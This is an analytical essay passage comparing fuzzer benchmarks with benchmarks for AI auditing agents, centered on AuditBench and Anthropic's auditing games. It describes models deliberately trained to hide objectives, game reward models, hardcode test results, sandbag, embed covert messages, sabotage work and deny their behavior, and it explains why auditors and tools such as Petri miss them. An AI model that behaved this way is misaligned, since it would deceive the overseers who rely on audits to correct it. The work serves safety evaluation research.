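With AddressSanitizer, AFL++ killed 34% of the mutants it executed, up from 28%. The share of all mutants it killed rose only from 8.8% to 9.1%, but this understates the benefit. On guetzli, AFL++ executed barely half as many mutants as before, perhaps because the sanitizer slowed the program down. On the other six targets, it killed 21% more mutants with the sanitizer. Coverage can't measure this improvement, because a sanitizer helps detect faults, not reach them. The mutation score is therefore more useful for comparing failure checks than it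 was for comparing these four fuzzers.

Other researchers use fuzzers to improve mutation testing. *Fuzzing-based Mutation Testing of C/C++ Software in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes MOTIF, which uses a fuzzer to run the original and mutated versions of a function one after the other. It also discusses Mu2, a fuzzer that favors inputs that kill more mutants. Mu2 killed more mutants than a conventional fuzzer did. If fuzzers like Mu2 become common, the mutation score will have the same weakness as coverage, because some of the fuzzers it measures will be designed to maximize it.

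### Making bugs by undoing fixes

Görz and colleagues also tested how realistic their mutants are. For 71 of the 100 most recent CVEs with a public fix in C or C++ code, they found a mutation that brings the vulnerability back. This count is generous, because some of these mutations break much more than the vulnerability involved. For example, one fix makes a program reject invalid data, and the matching mutation reverses the condition, so the program accepts the invalid data but rejects everything valid.

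The 71% figure is also consistent with the 1% that Papadakis and colleagues found, because most vulnerabilities can have a mutant that resembles them even if most mutants resemble no vulnerability. In that case, a score that weights all mutants equally mostly reflects the unrealistic ones.

*FIXREVERTER* starts from real fixes instead. It examines 814 CVEs and identifies three common fix patterns, which together cover 170 of the CVEs. The tool searches a program for code that matches a pattern and undoes it.

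| Pattern | Typical fix | How the tool undoes it | CVEs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abort | Add `if (p == NULL) return;` before the program uses *p* | Delete the check | 155 |
| Execute | Change `if (ready)` to `if (p != NULL && ready)` | Remove the added condition | 9 |
| Assign | Add `if (size > max) size = max;` | Delete the line | 16 |

(Ten CVEs fit two patterns.)

Code that looks like a fix may not prevent a bug. The tool therefore analyses the program without running it, and keeps a match only if the program seems able to reach it and the value in question later affects a memory access. This analysis discarded 71% of the matches. Some of the remaining bugs may still be impossible to trigger. The analysis also discards some bugs that can be triggered. When the developers ignored it for the abort pattern, AFL++ found 14 bugs that the analysis would have discarded, in addition to 102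 that it had approved.

The resulting suite, RevBugBench, contains nearly 8,000 bugs and can run on Google's FuzzBench. About 85% of the bugs come from the abort pattern, so the suite mainly tests whether a fuzzer can find missing checks. Its range is narrower than the 31 kinds of change Görz and colleagues used.

RevBugBench puts all the bugs for a program into one copy of it, which takes far less compute than fuzzing thousands of supermutants but lets the bugs interact. When an input crashes the program, RevBugBench identifies the bugs responsible by rerunning the input with each triggered bug on its own, then with pairs and larger groups, skipping any group that contains a cause already found. For example, an input might trigger bugs A, B, C and D, where A causes a crash alone and C and D cause one only together.

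In the original experiment, the five fuzzers found 221 such combinations and 219 bugs that cause a crash on their own. About half of the causes were combinations that might never occur in a program with fewer bugs. The reruns also can't recover a bug that a fuzzer missed because another bug kept crashing the program first.

According to *In the Magma chamber* (2025), the fuzzers reached 24% of the bugs in RevBugBench and triggered 8%. A bug counts as triggered when an input meets the condition that the deleted check used to catch. Only 219 bugs, about 3% of the suite, caused a crash by themselves, so many triggered bugs did not, even though the developers had compiled the programs with sanitizers.

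Researchers still disagree about artificial bugs. Schloegel and colleagues write that artificial injection often produces shallow bugs and that experts generally no longer recommend it. They make this criticism of suites like LAVA-M, and list RevBugBench separately as a suite that reverts fixes. *FirmReBugger* describes the realism of artificial bugs as still open to debate in 2026, and tests firmware with real bugs instead. One reason for this choice is that FIXREVERTER has to predict which code a program can reach, which is difficult for firmware because its behavior depends on the hardware.

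Automatic injection makes RevBugBench easier to update than Magma. If developers start tuning their fuzzers to RevBugBench, its maintainers can create a new version from other programs or a different selection of bugs without spending hours on each bug.

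## Testing auditing agents on models with planted behaviors

Nobody has a complete list of what is wrong with a real language model, so researchers test auditing agents on faults they create themselves, the same approach RevBugBench uses for fuzzers. They train an unwanted behavior into a model and check whether an agent that doesn't know about it can find it.

### Auditing games

An early test of this kind used people instead of agents. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game in which one team trained a model with a hidden objective and four other teams tried to discover it. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes how the first team planted the objective:

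1. Invent 52 errors that reward models might make. A reward model is an AI that scores a chatbot's answers during training, in imitation of human judgment. One invented error was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even for omelettes.
2. Train a chatbot, Claude 3.5 Haiku, on documents that present these errors as real.
3. Train it to exploit 47 of them.
4. Train it never to admit why it behaves this way.

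The chatbot also exploited errors it had not practiced exploiting. The 52 behaviors have nothing in common except that the chatbot believes reward models score them highly, so the team could be confident that it was pursuing high scores and not just repeating 47 separate habits it had practiced.

To win, an auditing team had to explain that the chatbot exploited errors in reward models, and list all 52 errors. Three of the four teams succeeded, after finding the small part of the training data that described the errors. The fourth team had no access to the training data. This suggests that access mattered, but if one team had failed at random, there was a one in four chance that it would be this one. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance.

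The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features people can interpret. The team gave the chatbot a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviors and looked at which features became active. This led to relevant training documents, but an ordinary search of the training data for text similar to the same sentence found them just as well, so the result doesn't on its own show that the tool can extract knowledge the chatbot was hiding. The sparse autoencoder did better in another test, which started from a chocolate omelette recipe. Searching for similar text found only more recipes, while the active features included some about errors in reward models.

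People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An auditing agent can start afresh as often as the experimenter likes. In July 2025, Anthropic reported results for three agents:

- An investigator, which looks for whatever is wrong with a model, solved the game above in 13% of runs. When many copies worked in parallel and an outer loop combined their findings, the figure rose to 42%.
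- An agent that writes tests for a given behavior produced tests that could tell models with the behavior from models without it in 88% of runs.
- An agent that holds many probing conversations uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviors, although a person still had to review the conversations it flagged.

Seven successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 35% to 93% on behaviors of this kind. The investigator's results have a different limitation, which is that they all come from one target model. More runs would make the 13% estimate more precise but would not show how well the agent does on other models, just as more trials on one program don't show how well a fuzzer does on others.

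### The 56 models of AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem with 56 target models. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, that plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 planted behaviors. Some behaviors, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others need a trigger. For example, a model with "Contextual Optimism" gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Another hides encoded messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when it believes it is producing training data.

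The researchers planted each behavior in two ways. One was to train Llama on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other was to train it on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which people observed the behavior in PRISM-4. These documents only describe the behavior, but training on them still made Llama show it.

Many of the resulting models admitted their behavior when asked. In an earlier version of the work, published in March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues reported confession rates of about 9% for transcript-trained models and 51% for document-trained ones. A model that confesses is too easy a target, so the researchers collected confessions, had another model rewrite them into harmless answers, and used these for a second round of training by one of two methods. Supervised training teaches the model to imitate the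 rewritten answers. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also uses the original confessions, as examples of what to avoid. Both methods include 1,000 conversations in which the assistant shows the planted behavior, so that the model keeps it. After KTO, the confession rates were about 1% and 2%, respectively.

There are 56 target models, one for each combination of 14 behaviors, two ways of planting the behavior and two ways of training the model not to confess it. The auditing agent is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It investigates a target until it has written 25,000 tokens (word fragments), then submits up to ten guesses about the planted behavior. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, receives the guesses and the correct answer and decides whether any guess captures it.

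The agent can always chat with the target and set its general instructions. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this default setup and 12 extensions of it. They ran each of the 13 configurations 16 times on every target model, for a total of 11,648 runs.

### Results by tool and by training method

Three of the additional tools change how the target model produces text. Prefilling makes the target's reply start with words the agent chooses. User sampling has the target write the user's next message instead of the assistant's. Text completion drops the chat format and has the target continue raw text. Each also comes in a "scaffolded" version, where a second model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at once and the agent gets all the results.

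| Tools in addition to chat | Runs in which the agent found the behavior |
| --- | --- |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, another auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The tool in the last row is one of five "white-box" tools, which read or change the target model's internal activity. It steers the model by adding a fixed pattern that distinguishes honest answers from dishonest ones. A second steering tool uses a pattern derived from confessions. The others are sparse autoencoders, the logit lens (which shows what the model would predict if it stopped partway through its computation), and activation oracles (models trained to describe another model's internal activity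 in words).

How the researchers trained the target models mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over tools, the agent found 51.3% of the behaviors in document-trained models with supervised training against confession, and 22.2% in transcript-trained models with KTO. The value of each tool also varied with the training:

- Scaffolded text completion reached 86.6% on document-trained models with supervised training against confession and 82.6% on those with KTO. Since its overall average was 58.0%, it must have averaged only about 31% on transcript-trained models.
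- White-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with supervised training, made almost no difference on the corresponding transcript-trained models, and lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with KTO.
- On transcript-trained models with KTO, 9 of the 12 additional tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

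A tool's apparent usefulness in AuditBench depends on how the target models were trained. Scaffolded text completion would have looked like a near-solution to auditing if the benchmark had included only document-trained models, but hardly any tool would have seemed worth having if it had included only transcript-trained models with KTO. Similarly, AFL++'s lead over libFuzzer depends on program size.

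Text completion probably works so well on document-trained models because it matches the format of their training. A model trained on 40,000 documents about PRISM-4's strange behavior may simply write another one when given text to complete. LAVA-M's magic values similarly favored fuzzers with a feature for one kind of comparison. A tool that recovers planted documents is only useful in a real audit if real misbehavior also comes from documents that describe it.

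The success of tools that only use a model's text may not extend to other kinds of hidden behavior. The UK AI Security Institute ran auditing games on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on capability tests than it could. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, Taylor and colleagues (2025) found in these games that access to the model's inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify the sandbagging models. A plausible reason is that a model hiding an ability gives weak answers, just as a less capable model would. Flattery or a preference for one country, by contrast, shows in the text.

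### Are planted behaviors like real ones?

Mutation testing researchers faced the same question about artificial bugs. Just and colleagues compared mutants with 357 faults that developers had made by accident. A similar test for planted behaviors would need a large set of hidden behaviors that arose by accident in ordinary training and that researchers had independently confirmed. Without such a set, the evidence is indirect, and much of it suggests that planted behaviors are easier to find than accidental ones.

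AuditBench's models are narrow fine-tunes, which are finished models given a short extra round of training on one subject. Minder and colleagues (2025) showed that such training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's internal activity. An agent that compared this activity before and after fine-tuning could infer the subject of the training much more accurately than one that only prompted the model. Sheshadri and colleagues cite this work as a reason their models may be easier to audit than models whose problems emerge more diffusely.

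*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* exploits this weakness on AuditBench. One of its two methods subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and keeps only the strongest direction of change. On document-trained models, this method improved substantially on earlier ones, even though it would discard nearly all of a planted behavior that was spread evenly over the whole difference. On transcript-trained models, it stayed close to the baseline, so planted behaviors do not all leave equally readable traces.

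These traces could give an unfair advantage to tools that compare a model with an earlier version of itself. The difference between a fine-tuned Llama and the original comes almost entirely from the planted behavior and the training to hide it, whereas the difference between two versions of a commercial model also includes everything else the developer changed. AuditBench's own white-box tools examine only the target model, so they may benefit less from the traces, and their modest results don't show how well a comparison tool would perform.

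Planted behaviors can also be weaker than their labels suggest. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each of their 56 targets in 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behavior, and all of them showed it more strongly than the original Llama. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter standard, fixed before the test, to 13 AuditBench models, with Qwen3-14B as the control. A model had to show its behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference between its rate and the control's had to be above 20 percentage points. Seven of the 13 models passed.

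The two results are compatible, since a model can exceed its baseline and still fall short of 50%. The stricter check doesn't cover the Llama models behind AuditBench's main results, but it does show that an agent can miss a behavior because the target hardly exhibits it. Such targets lower every agent's score without favoring any agent, like the bugs in Magma that may be impossible to trigger.

Planting one behavior can create others by accident. After their first experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues searched the agent's records for behaviors they had not intended. In about 20% of the records, a target model finished its answer and then invented a reply from the user. Nearly all of these models had been trained with KTO. A bug in the training data caused the behavior. On average, 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. The researchers corrected the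 data, retrained the models and repeated all their experiments, so the current figures differ from those of March 2026. For example, the success rate with chat alone fell from about 37% to 35.5%.

In the worst affected model, the correction reduced the share of flagged answers from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining flags were false alarms. Further checks on three retrained models found smaller side effects. The models sometimes made up facts about themselves, such as their number of parameters, or went off on tangents.

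### Ten guesses at no cost

AuditBench gives an agent full credit if any of its ten guesses is right. The agent's instructions encourage it to use most of the ten and to keep guesses it is unsure about. An agent that names the behavior in its first and only guess therefore scores the same as one that names it after nine wrong guesses.

With ten guesses, even an agent that learns nothing from the target will sometimes be right. Suppose it always submits ten common worries about language models, and each has a 3% chance of matching the planted behavior. The chance that at least one matches is

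1 − 0.97¹⁰ = 26%,

compared with 3% for a single guess. If the chance per guess is 1%, ten guesses succeed 10% of the time. The real figure may be lower still, because the judge model's instructions say that vague or general observations don't count. But several of the 14 behaviors, such as flattery and agreeing with mistaken users, are things that a well-read agent would suspect in any chatbot.

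To measure how often guesses match a planted behavior when the agent has found nothing, an experimenter could run the agent on the original Llama, which has nothing planted, and have the judge compare its guesses with each of the 14 behaviors. A 22% match rate on the models with planted behaviors would mean much more if this baseline were 5% than if it were 18%.

Under the rule, an agent also gets no credit for finding real problems that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the original Llama's own quirks, and they acknowledge that an agent may report one of these instead of the planted behavior. If the original Llama tends to agree with mistaken users, for example, an agent that reports this gets full credit on the model trained to defer to users but none on the model with a secret loyalty to Russia, even though the report is equally true of both. An agent that noticed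 the made-up facts described above would also get no credit.

Magma, too, counts only the bugs on its list. But a fuzzer's user can rerun a crashing input in seconds, so a false report wastes little time. Checking whether a model has a subtle political bias can take hours. If an agent submits ten distinct guesses, at most one is the planted behavior, and in a real audit someone would have to investigate all ten. An experimenter who cares about this extra work could also report the success rate for the agent's first guess alone, and the number of guesses that fail a follow-up test.

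### How judge errors distort a comparison

Sheshadri and colleagues publish the instructions for the judge model that decides whether a guess matches the planted behavior, but they don't report the judge's error rate.

Checks of other judge models give a rough idea of what to expect. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), three judge models independently scored conversations produced by Petri for harmful compliance, sycophancy, and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). Their agreement, measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect (Krippendorff's alpha), was between 0.63 and 0.75. Two of the judges ranked the conversations very similarly, with correlations around 0.9, but the third's correlations with them were only 0.60 to 0.73. An experiment's result could therefore depend on which judge it used. Even judges that agree may be inaccurate, since they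 can share a mistake.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) compares three judge models with a person who did not know their verdicts. The person reviewed ten audits for each judge and agreed with one of the judges on only seven. The paper attributes the disagreement to the person misreading the scoring rules. That may be right, but confirming it would take a second reviewer. The sample deliberately included borderline cases, so it probably understates the judges' accuracy on typical ones. The paper warns that ten audits per judge can reveal only large errors. Even if a judge and a person agree on all ten, the judge's error rate could be as high as 26%, because a judge with that error rate would still get ten in a row right 5% of the time.

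The effect of such errors on a comparison is easy to calculate. Let *p* be the share of runs in which an agent really names the behavior, *s* the share of correct submissions that the judge accepts, and *f* the share of wrong submissions that it accepts. The measured success rate is

*q* = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*).

If *s* and *f* are the same for two agents, the measured difference between them is (*s* − *f*) times the real difference, so the errors make the agents look more alike than they are. If *s* or *f* differs between the agents, the errors can create a difference where none exists. In each of these invented examples, the judge accepts 90% of correct submissions.

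| Wrong submissions accepted | Real success rates of A and B | Measured success rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% for both agents | 60% and 40% | 58% and 42% |
| 5% for A, 25% for B | 60% and 40% | 56% and 51% |
| 25% for A, 5% for B | 40% and 40% | 51% and 39% |

In the first row, the difference shrinks from 20 points to 16. The number of runs needed to detect a difference is inversely proportional to its square, so the experimenter needs about 1.6 times as many. In the second row, most of A's lead disappears, and in the third, A appears 12 points better than an equally good agent.

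The ten-guess rule makes unequal errors more likely. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts any single wrong guess 2% of the time. If these errors are independent, it accepts 18% of submissions with ten wrong guesses and 4% of those with two. A tool that prompts the agent to write more guesses, or broader ones, would raise the agent's score without helping it find anything.

AuditBench's largest difference is too big for judge errors to explain. If scaffolded text completion were really no better than chat alone, and the judge made no errors on the chat runs, the judge would have to accept 35% of the wrong text-completion submissions to raise the score from 35.5% to 58.0%. The smaller differences are less secure. Chat alone did better than chat with Petri's reports by 4.6 points, and the judge could produce that gap by accepting 7% of the wrong submissions in one configuration and none in the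 other.

An experimenter who knows the error rates can correct for them by solving the formula for *p*:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

To estimate the rates, people have to label a random sample of submissions from each configuration without seeing the judge's verdicts. Ten submissions are far too few. If the judge accepts none of 300 wrong submissions, its true false-acceptance rate is probably below 1%.

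### Useful tools that don't help the agent

Running the full agent is expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool on its own. They applied the tool to a target model in a fixed way and evaluated the output in two ways. In the first, a model read all of the output at once and made ten guesses about the planted behavior. In the second, a judge model that knew the behavior decided whether each piece of output would help an auditor find it.

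Some tools did well when tested in isolation but did not help the agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. Isolated tests are a proxy measure, like coverage for fuzzers. A tool can produce a clue without the agent finding the planted behavior, just as a fuzzer can execute the faulty line without triggering the bug. The researchers give three reasons why a clue may not help the agent.

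An agent may not use the tool it is given. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it, so the success rate for that configuration mostly measures how well the agent does by chatting alone and is little evidence about text completion. When the agent used prefilling, it often supplied an opening that the target model would probably have chosen anyway. The scaffolded versions avoid both problems because they generate many varied prompts in a single call.

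A tool can also distract the agent. When the agent read Petri's reports, it questioned the target about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and in half of those runs its questions were about ideas taken from the reports, such as self-preservation. With the reports, it identified the model that defers to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but identified the model that cares strongly about animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Steering toward honesty also misled the agent, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have.

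Finally, recognizing a clue is easier for someone who knows the answer. One planted behavior is to cheat on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed features about programming contests, which a judge who knows the answer can easily connect to the behavior. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behavior.

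The gap may be due to this agent as much as to the tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that scaffolding may matter less as agents become more capable. A human team found sparse autoencoders very useful in the 2025 auditing game, though on a different target model and with access to its training data. The success rates in AuditBench thus measure a tool and an agent together, and the ranking of tools may change when a stronger agent or a person uses them.

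The cases also don't show how poor the proxy is on average. Böhme and colleagues measured this for fuzzers by ranking ten of them by coverage and by bugs found, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.50. The same calculation for AuditBench's tools would show whether tests in isolation are good enough to pick out promising tools, even if they sometimes pick a wrong one.

### Evidence, hypothesis and answer

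Magma records whether a fuzzer reached a bug, triggered it and detected it. An audit has three similar stages, in which the agent obtains evidence of the behavior, forms the right hypothesis, and names the behavior in its final answer. The table sorts some of AuditBench's cases by how far the agent got.

| Planted behavior and tool | Evidence | Right hypothesis | Named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
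| Only praises Anthropic researchers; chat alone, most runs | no | no | no |
| Hardcodes test results; sparse autoencoder | yes, features about programming contests | no | no |
| Becomes ever more enthusiastic during a conversation; Petri's reports | yes, the reports describe it | no, the agent took it for sycophancy | no |
| Opposes AI regulation; sparse autoencoder, 8 of 16 runs | yes, features about regulation | yes | yes |

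In the first row, the agent needs a better way to trigger the behavior. Scaffolded user sampling provides one by having the target model write user messages. The model invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested this idea in conversation. It found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one, both with supervised training against confession. In the second and third rows, the agent already has the evidence, so more prompts won't help unless it also interprets the evidence better.

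An agent could also form the right hypothesis but fail at the last stage, for example by dropping it when cutting its list to ten or wording it too vaguely for the judge. AuditBench's agent keeps a research log, so an experimenter could check how often this happens.

The comparison with Magma is inexact, because a fuzzer can't trigger a bug without reaching it, while an agent can guess a behavior without any evidence. Magma's first two levels also depend on whether a condition written into the program is true or false, whereas an agent's evidence comes in degrees and a model has to judge whether there is enough of it.

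An auditing agent can also find evidence of a behavior without triggering it. The features about regulation were active on 50 general prompts, before the agent had asked about any law. This is more like reading a suspicious line of code than triggering a bug. Finally, a sanitizer does most of the detection in Magma, and it works the same way for every fuzzer. An auditing agent has to notice the problem itself, so a low score can result from poor prompting or poor judgment.

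### Clean models and the validation of Petri and Bloom

All of AuditBench's target models have a planted behavior, and the agent is told this, so the suite can't measure how often an agent would accuse a harmless model. A blind game at Anthropic in January 2026, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, did include harmless models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and added two versions without such training. The saboteurs had not learned to hide what they were doing. Anthropic's internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who did not know which models were the saboteurs had two hours to examine the results.

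The researcher classified all five models correctly. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the others. Someone who tossed a coin for each model would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right, so the score alone is limited evidence. He also found explicit examples of sabotage in all three saboteurs, which are more convincing.

Without the researcher, Petri's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three. Its notes on individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, so in terms of the three stages, Petri had the evidence but lost it before the final answer, when it combined thousands of conversations. For example, if 20 of 2,000 conversations score 9 for misbehavior and the rest score 3, the average is 3.06, hardly different from that of a model that always scores 3. The researcher succeeded by reading the conversations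 with the highest scores.

The choice of harmless models also affected the verdict on Petri. Both harmless models behaved worse in general than Anthropic's commercial version of Claude, which masked the saboteurs' higher scores. Treutlein and colleagues report that Petri would have succeeded on its own if they had compared the saboteurs with the commercial version.

The first published evidence for Petri came from real models rather than models with planted behaviors. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports that the tool, starting from 111 short instructions, brought out deception, attempts to evade oversight and other misaligned behavior in 14 leading models. Like a list of new vulnerabilities found by a fuzzer, this shows that the tool finds problems, but not what share of problems it misses.

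AuditBench can measure that share, but its result for Petri is hard to interpret. The auditing agent did worse with Petri's reports than without them. But the agent used Petri's standard instructions, which mostly concern opportunities for sabotage, while most of AuditBench's behaviors are of other kinds. A fuzzer would also do badly if it were given image files as seeds for a program that reads videos. The result is therefore weak evidence about what Petri could find with better instructions.

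Bloom, another Anthropic tool, has a narrower task. The user describes a behavior, and Bloom writes and runs tests that measure how often a model shows it. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, its developers validated it on a small set of models with planted behaviors. This kind of check is easier to score than an open-ended audit, because a good test should give a model with the behavior a higher score than one without it. The check can't show whether Bloom would help with a behavior that nobody has thought to describe.

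## Variance, baselines and budgets when auditing agents are compared

AuditBench's agent found the planted behavior in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the target model, and in 30.9% when it could also read Petri's reports. Each figure comes from 896 runs. Judge errors could explain the gap. If there were none, whether luck is a plausible explanation depends on what varies from one run to the next, and on whether the claim is about these target models or about auditing in general.

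### What varies between audits

At least five things can change the outcome of an audit:

- The agent picks its words partly at random, so it asks different questions in each run.
- The target model's answers are random too, and a behavior that appears in one conversation out of twenty may not appear in a given run.
- The judge model may accept one submission and reject another with the same meaning.
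- Some behaviors are easier to find than others, and a tool that helps with one may not help with another.
- The way researchers train a target model affects how much it gives away.

Repeating an audit averages out the randomness in the agent, the target model and, to some extent, the judge. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* presents a statistical framework for assessing a judge's reliability in the same analysis that answers the main research question. Repetition doesn't average out variation that comes from the choice of behavior or training method. In March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues wrote that 16 runs per target model give reliable estimates of each tool's success rate. This is true for their 56 target models, but not necessarily for others.

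All 16 runs on a target model read the same 50 reports, which Petri produced by examining the model beforehand, so poor reports would hurt the results of all 16 runs. The runs also share a target model that came from a single training run, and a second attempt to plant the same behavior might produce a model that is easier or harder to audit.

The runs on one behavior have even more in common. AuditBench has four target models per behavior, so each tool gets 64 runs on each one. If Petri's reports draw the agent's attention to sabotage and it therefore overlooks a model's concern for animals, it will tend to do so in all 64 runs. Those runs are strong evidence about how the tool performs on animal welfare, but weak evidence about how it would perform on other behaviors someone might plant. For a claim about behaviors in general, each behavior is closer to one observation than to 64, just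 as each program is one observation in a general claim about fuzzers.

### Clustered and paired standard errors

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for this situation. Miller wrote them for question-and-answer tests of language models, where several questions may refer to the same passage of text and so form a cluster. In AuditBench, the runs on one behavior form a cluster.

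For *n* results with mean *s̄*, the ordinary standard error SE is their standard deviation divided by √*n*. The clustered version is

SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)),

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different results from the same cluster. If results in a cluster tend to lie on the same side of the mean, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. If they are unrelated, the products cancel out and the ordinary error remains. The correction can be large. When Miller applied it to Anthropic models, the error became 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test, and 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another one.

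A comparison can also become more precise if both tools face the same target models, because some models are easy for both and some are hard for both. With a correlation *r* between the two tools' scores, the error of the difference is

SE(paired) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2*r* × SE_A × SE_B).

If the two errors are equal, pairing reduces the variance by the fraction *r*. (For a correlation of 0.5, Miller's own example gives a reduction of one third, but his formula gives one half.)

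Clustering and pairing can be combined. For each result, take the difference between the two tools and subtract the average difference. Add these up within each cluster to get *D*. The error is then

SE(paired, clustered) = √(Σ*D*²) / *n*.

### Petri's reports and plain chat

The published counts are enough to apply this to Petri, although Sheshadri and colleagues report the two success rates without a standard error for the difference. The calculation here is not theirs. Over 896 runs, 35.5% is 318 successes and 30.9% is 277, so the agent succeeded 41 fewer times with the reports, or 2.9 fewer times per behavior on average.

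| Behavior | Successes, chat alone | Successes, with Petri's reports | Difference | *D* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defers to users | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 | +24 | 26.9 |
| Cares about animal welfare | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64 | −23 | −20.1 |
| The other twelve | 241 of 768 | 199 of 768 | −42 | −0.6 each, if equal |

If all 896 runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

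√((0.355 × 0.645 + 0.309 × 0.691) / 896) = 2.2 percentage points.

The 4.6-point gap would then be 2.1 standard errors (*p* = 0.04), and many papers would state that Petri's reports make the agent worse.

The clustered calculation needs the difference for every behavior, and the text gives only two. But the error is smallest if the other twelve differences are all equal, so assuming that gives a lower limit:

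√(26.9² + 20.1² + 12 × 0.6²) / 896 = 3.75 percentage points.

This formula assumes many clusters. With only 14, statisticians usually multiply the result by √(14/13), which gives 3.9 points. The gap is therefore at most 1.2 standard errors, and *p* is at least 0.26. A 95% confidence interval would run from about −13 to +4 points at its narrowest. AuditBench gives no good evidence that Petri's reports make this agent better or worse on behaviors in general.

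The ordinary standard error is appropriate for the narrower claim that the reports lowered the success rate on these 56 models. It may be slightly too large, because all the models got the same number of runs. The data are also strong evidence that the reports help with one behavior and hurt with another. Both effects are more than four standard errors, too large to explain by the selection of these two behaviors from 14. An auditor who has the budget for both configurations would do better to run both than to choose the one with the higher average.

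### Twelve comparisons with one baseline

Scaffolded text completion was AuditBench's best tool, with a success rate of 58.0%. Sheshadri and colleagues plot the success rate for each target model but print only a few of the values. Even without the rest, one can calculate how much a tool's gain could vary between behaviors before its lead stopped being statistically significant.

With 14 behaviors, a gap must be at least 2.16 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. But AuditBench compares 12 tools with the same baseline, so the Bonferroni correction raises the threshold to 3.47 standard errors.

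| Tool | Gap to chat alone | Gap in ordinary standard errors | Largest standard deviation between behaviors, one test | Same, twelve tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scaffolded text completion | +22.5 points | 9.8 | 39 | 24 |
| Scaffolded user sampling | +17.7 | 7.7 | 31 | 19 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | +16.1 | 7.0 | 28 | 17 |
| Steering toward honesty | −13.2 | 6.2 | 23 | 14 |
| Petri's reports | −4.6 | 2.1 | 8 | 5 |

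The effect of Petri's reports has a standard deviation between behaviors of at least 14.6 points, so it fails both tests. The gains from the best tool, scaffolded text completion, could vary considerably more and still pass. If it raised the success rate by 45 points on seven behaviors and did nothing for the other seven, the standard deviation would be 23.4 points, just under the limit. Its lead therefore probably holds for other behaviors of this kind. The harm from steering toward honesty would narrowly fail after correction if it varied as much as the effect of Petri's reports, even though it is 6.2 ordinary standard errors from zero.

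These limits apply only to new behaviors planted in the same four ways, not to other training methods. Most of scaffolded text completion's lead comes from document-trained models, and AuditBench has only two ways of planting a behavior, far too few to estimate how the lead would vary across others.

Sharing a baseline also correlates the errors in the twelve comparisons. If chat alone had an unlucky set of runs, every tool would look better than it is. The baseline should therefore get more runs than any single tool, and a standard rule is to give it √*k* times as many when there are *k* tools. AuditBench's 11,648 runs would then split into about 2,610 for chat alone and 753 for each tool, which would reduce the error from run-to-run variation by about 12%.

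### More behaviors or more runs

The standard deviation of 14.6 points for Petri's reports mixes real differences between behaviors with luck. Luck alone would produce about 8.3 points with 64 runs of each configuration per behavior. Subtracting the variances leaves √(14.6² − 8.3²), or 12 points, for the real differences. With *B* behaviors and *R* runs of each configuration per behavior, the standard error is then

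√((12² + 66.5²/*R*) / *B*),

where 66.5 points is the standard deviation of the difference between two single runs.

| Behaviors | Runs per behavior | Total runs per configuration | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 64 | 896 | 3.9 |
| 14 | 640 | 8,960 | 3.3 |
| 28 | 32 | 896 | 3.2 |
| 56 | 16 | 896 | 2.7 |

Doubling the number of behaviors and halving the audits on each reduces the error slightly more than running ten times as many audits on the original 14. With 14 behaviors, the error cannot fall below 3.2 points, however many audits are run.

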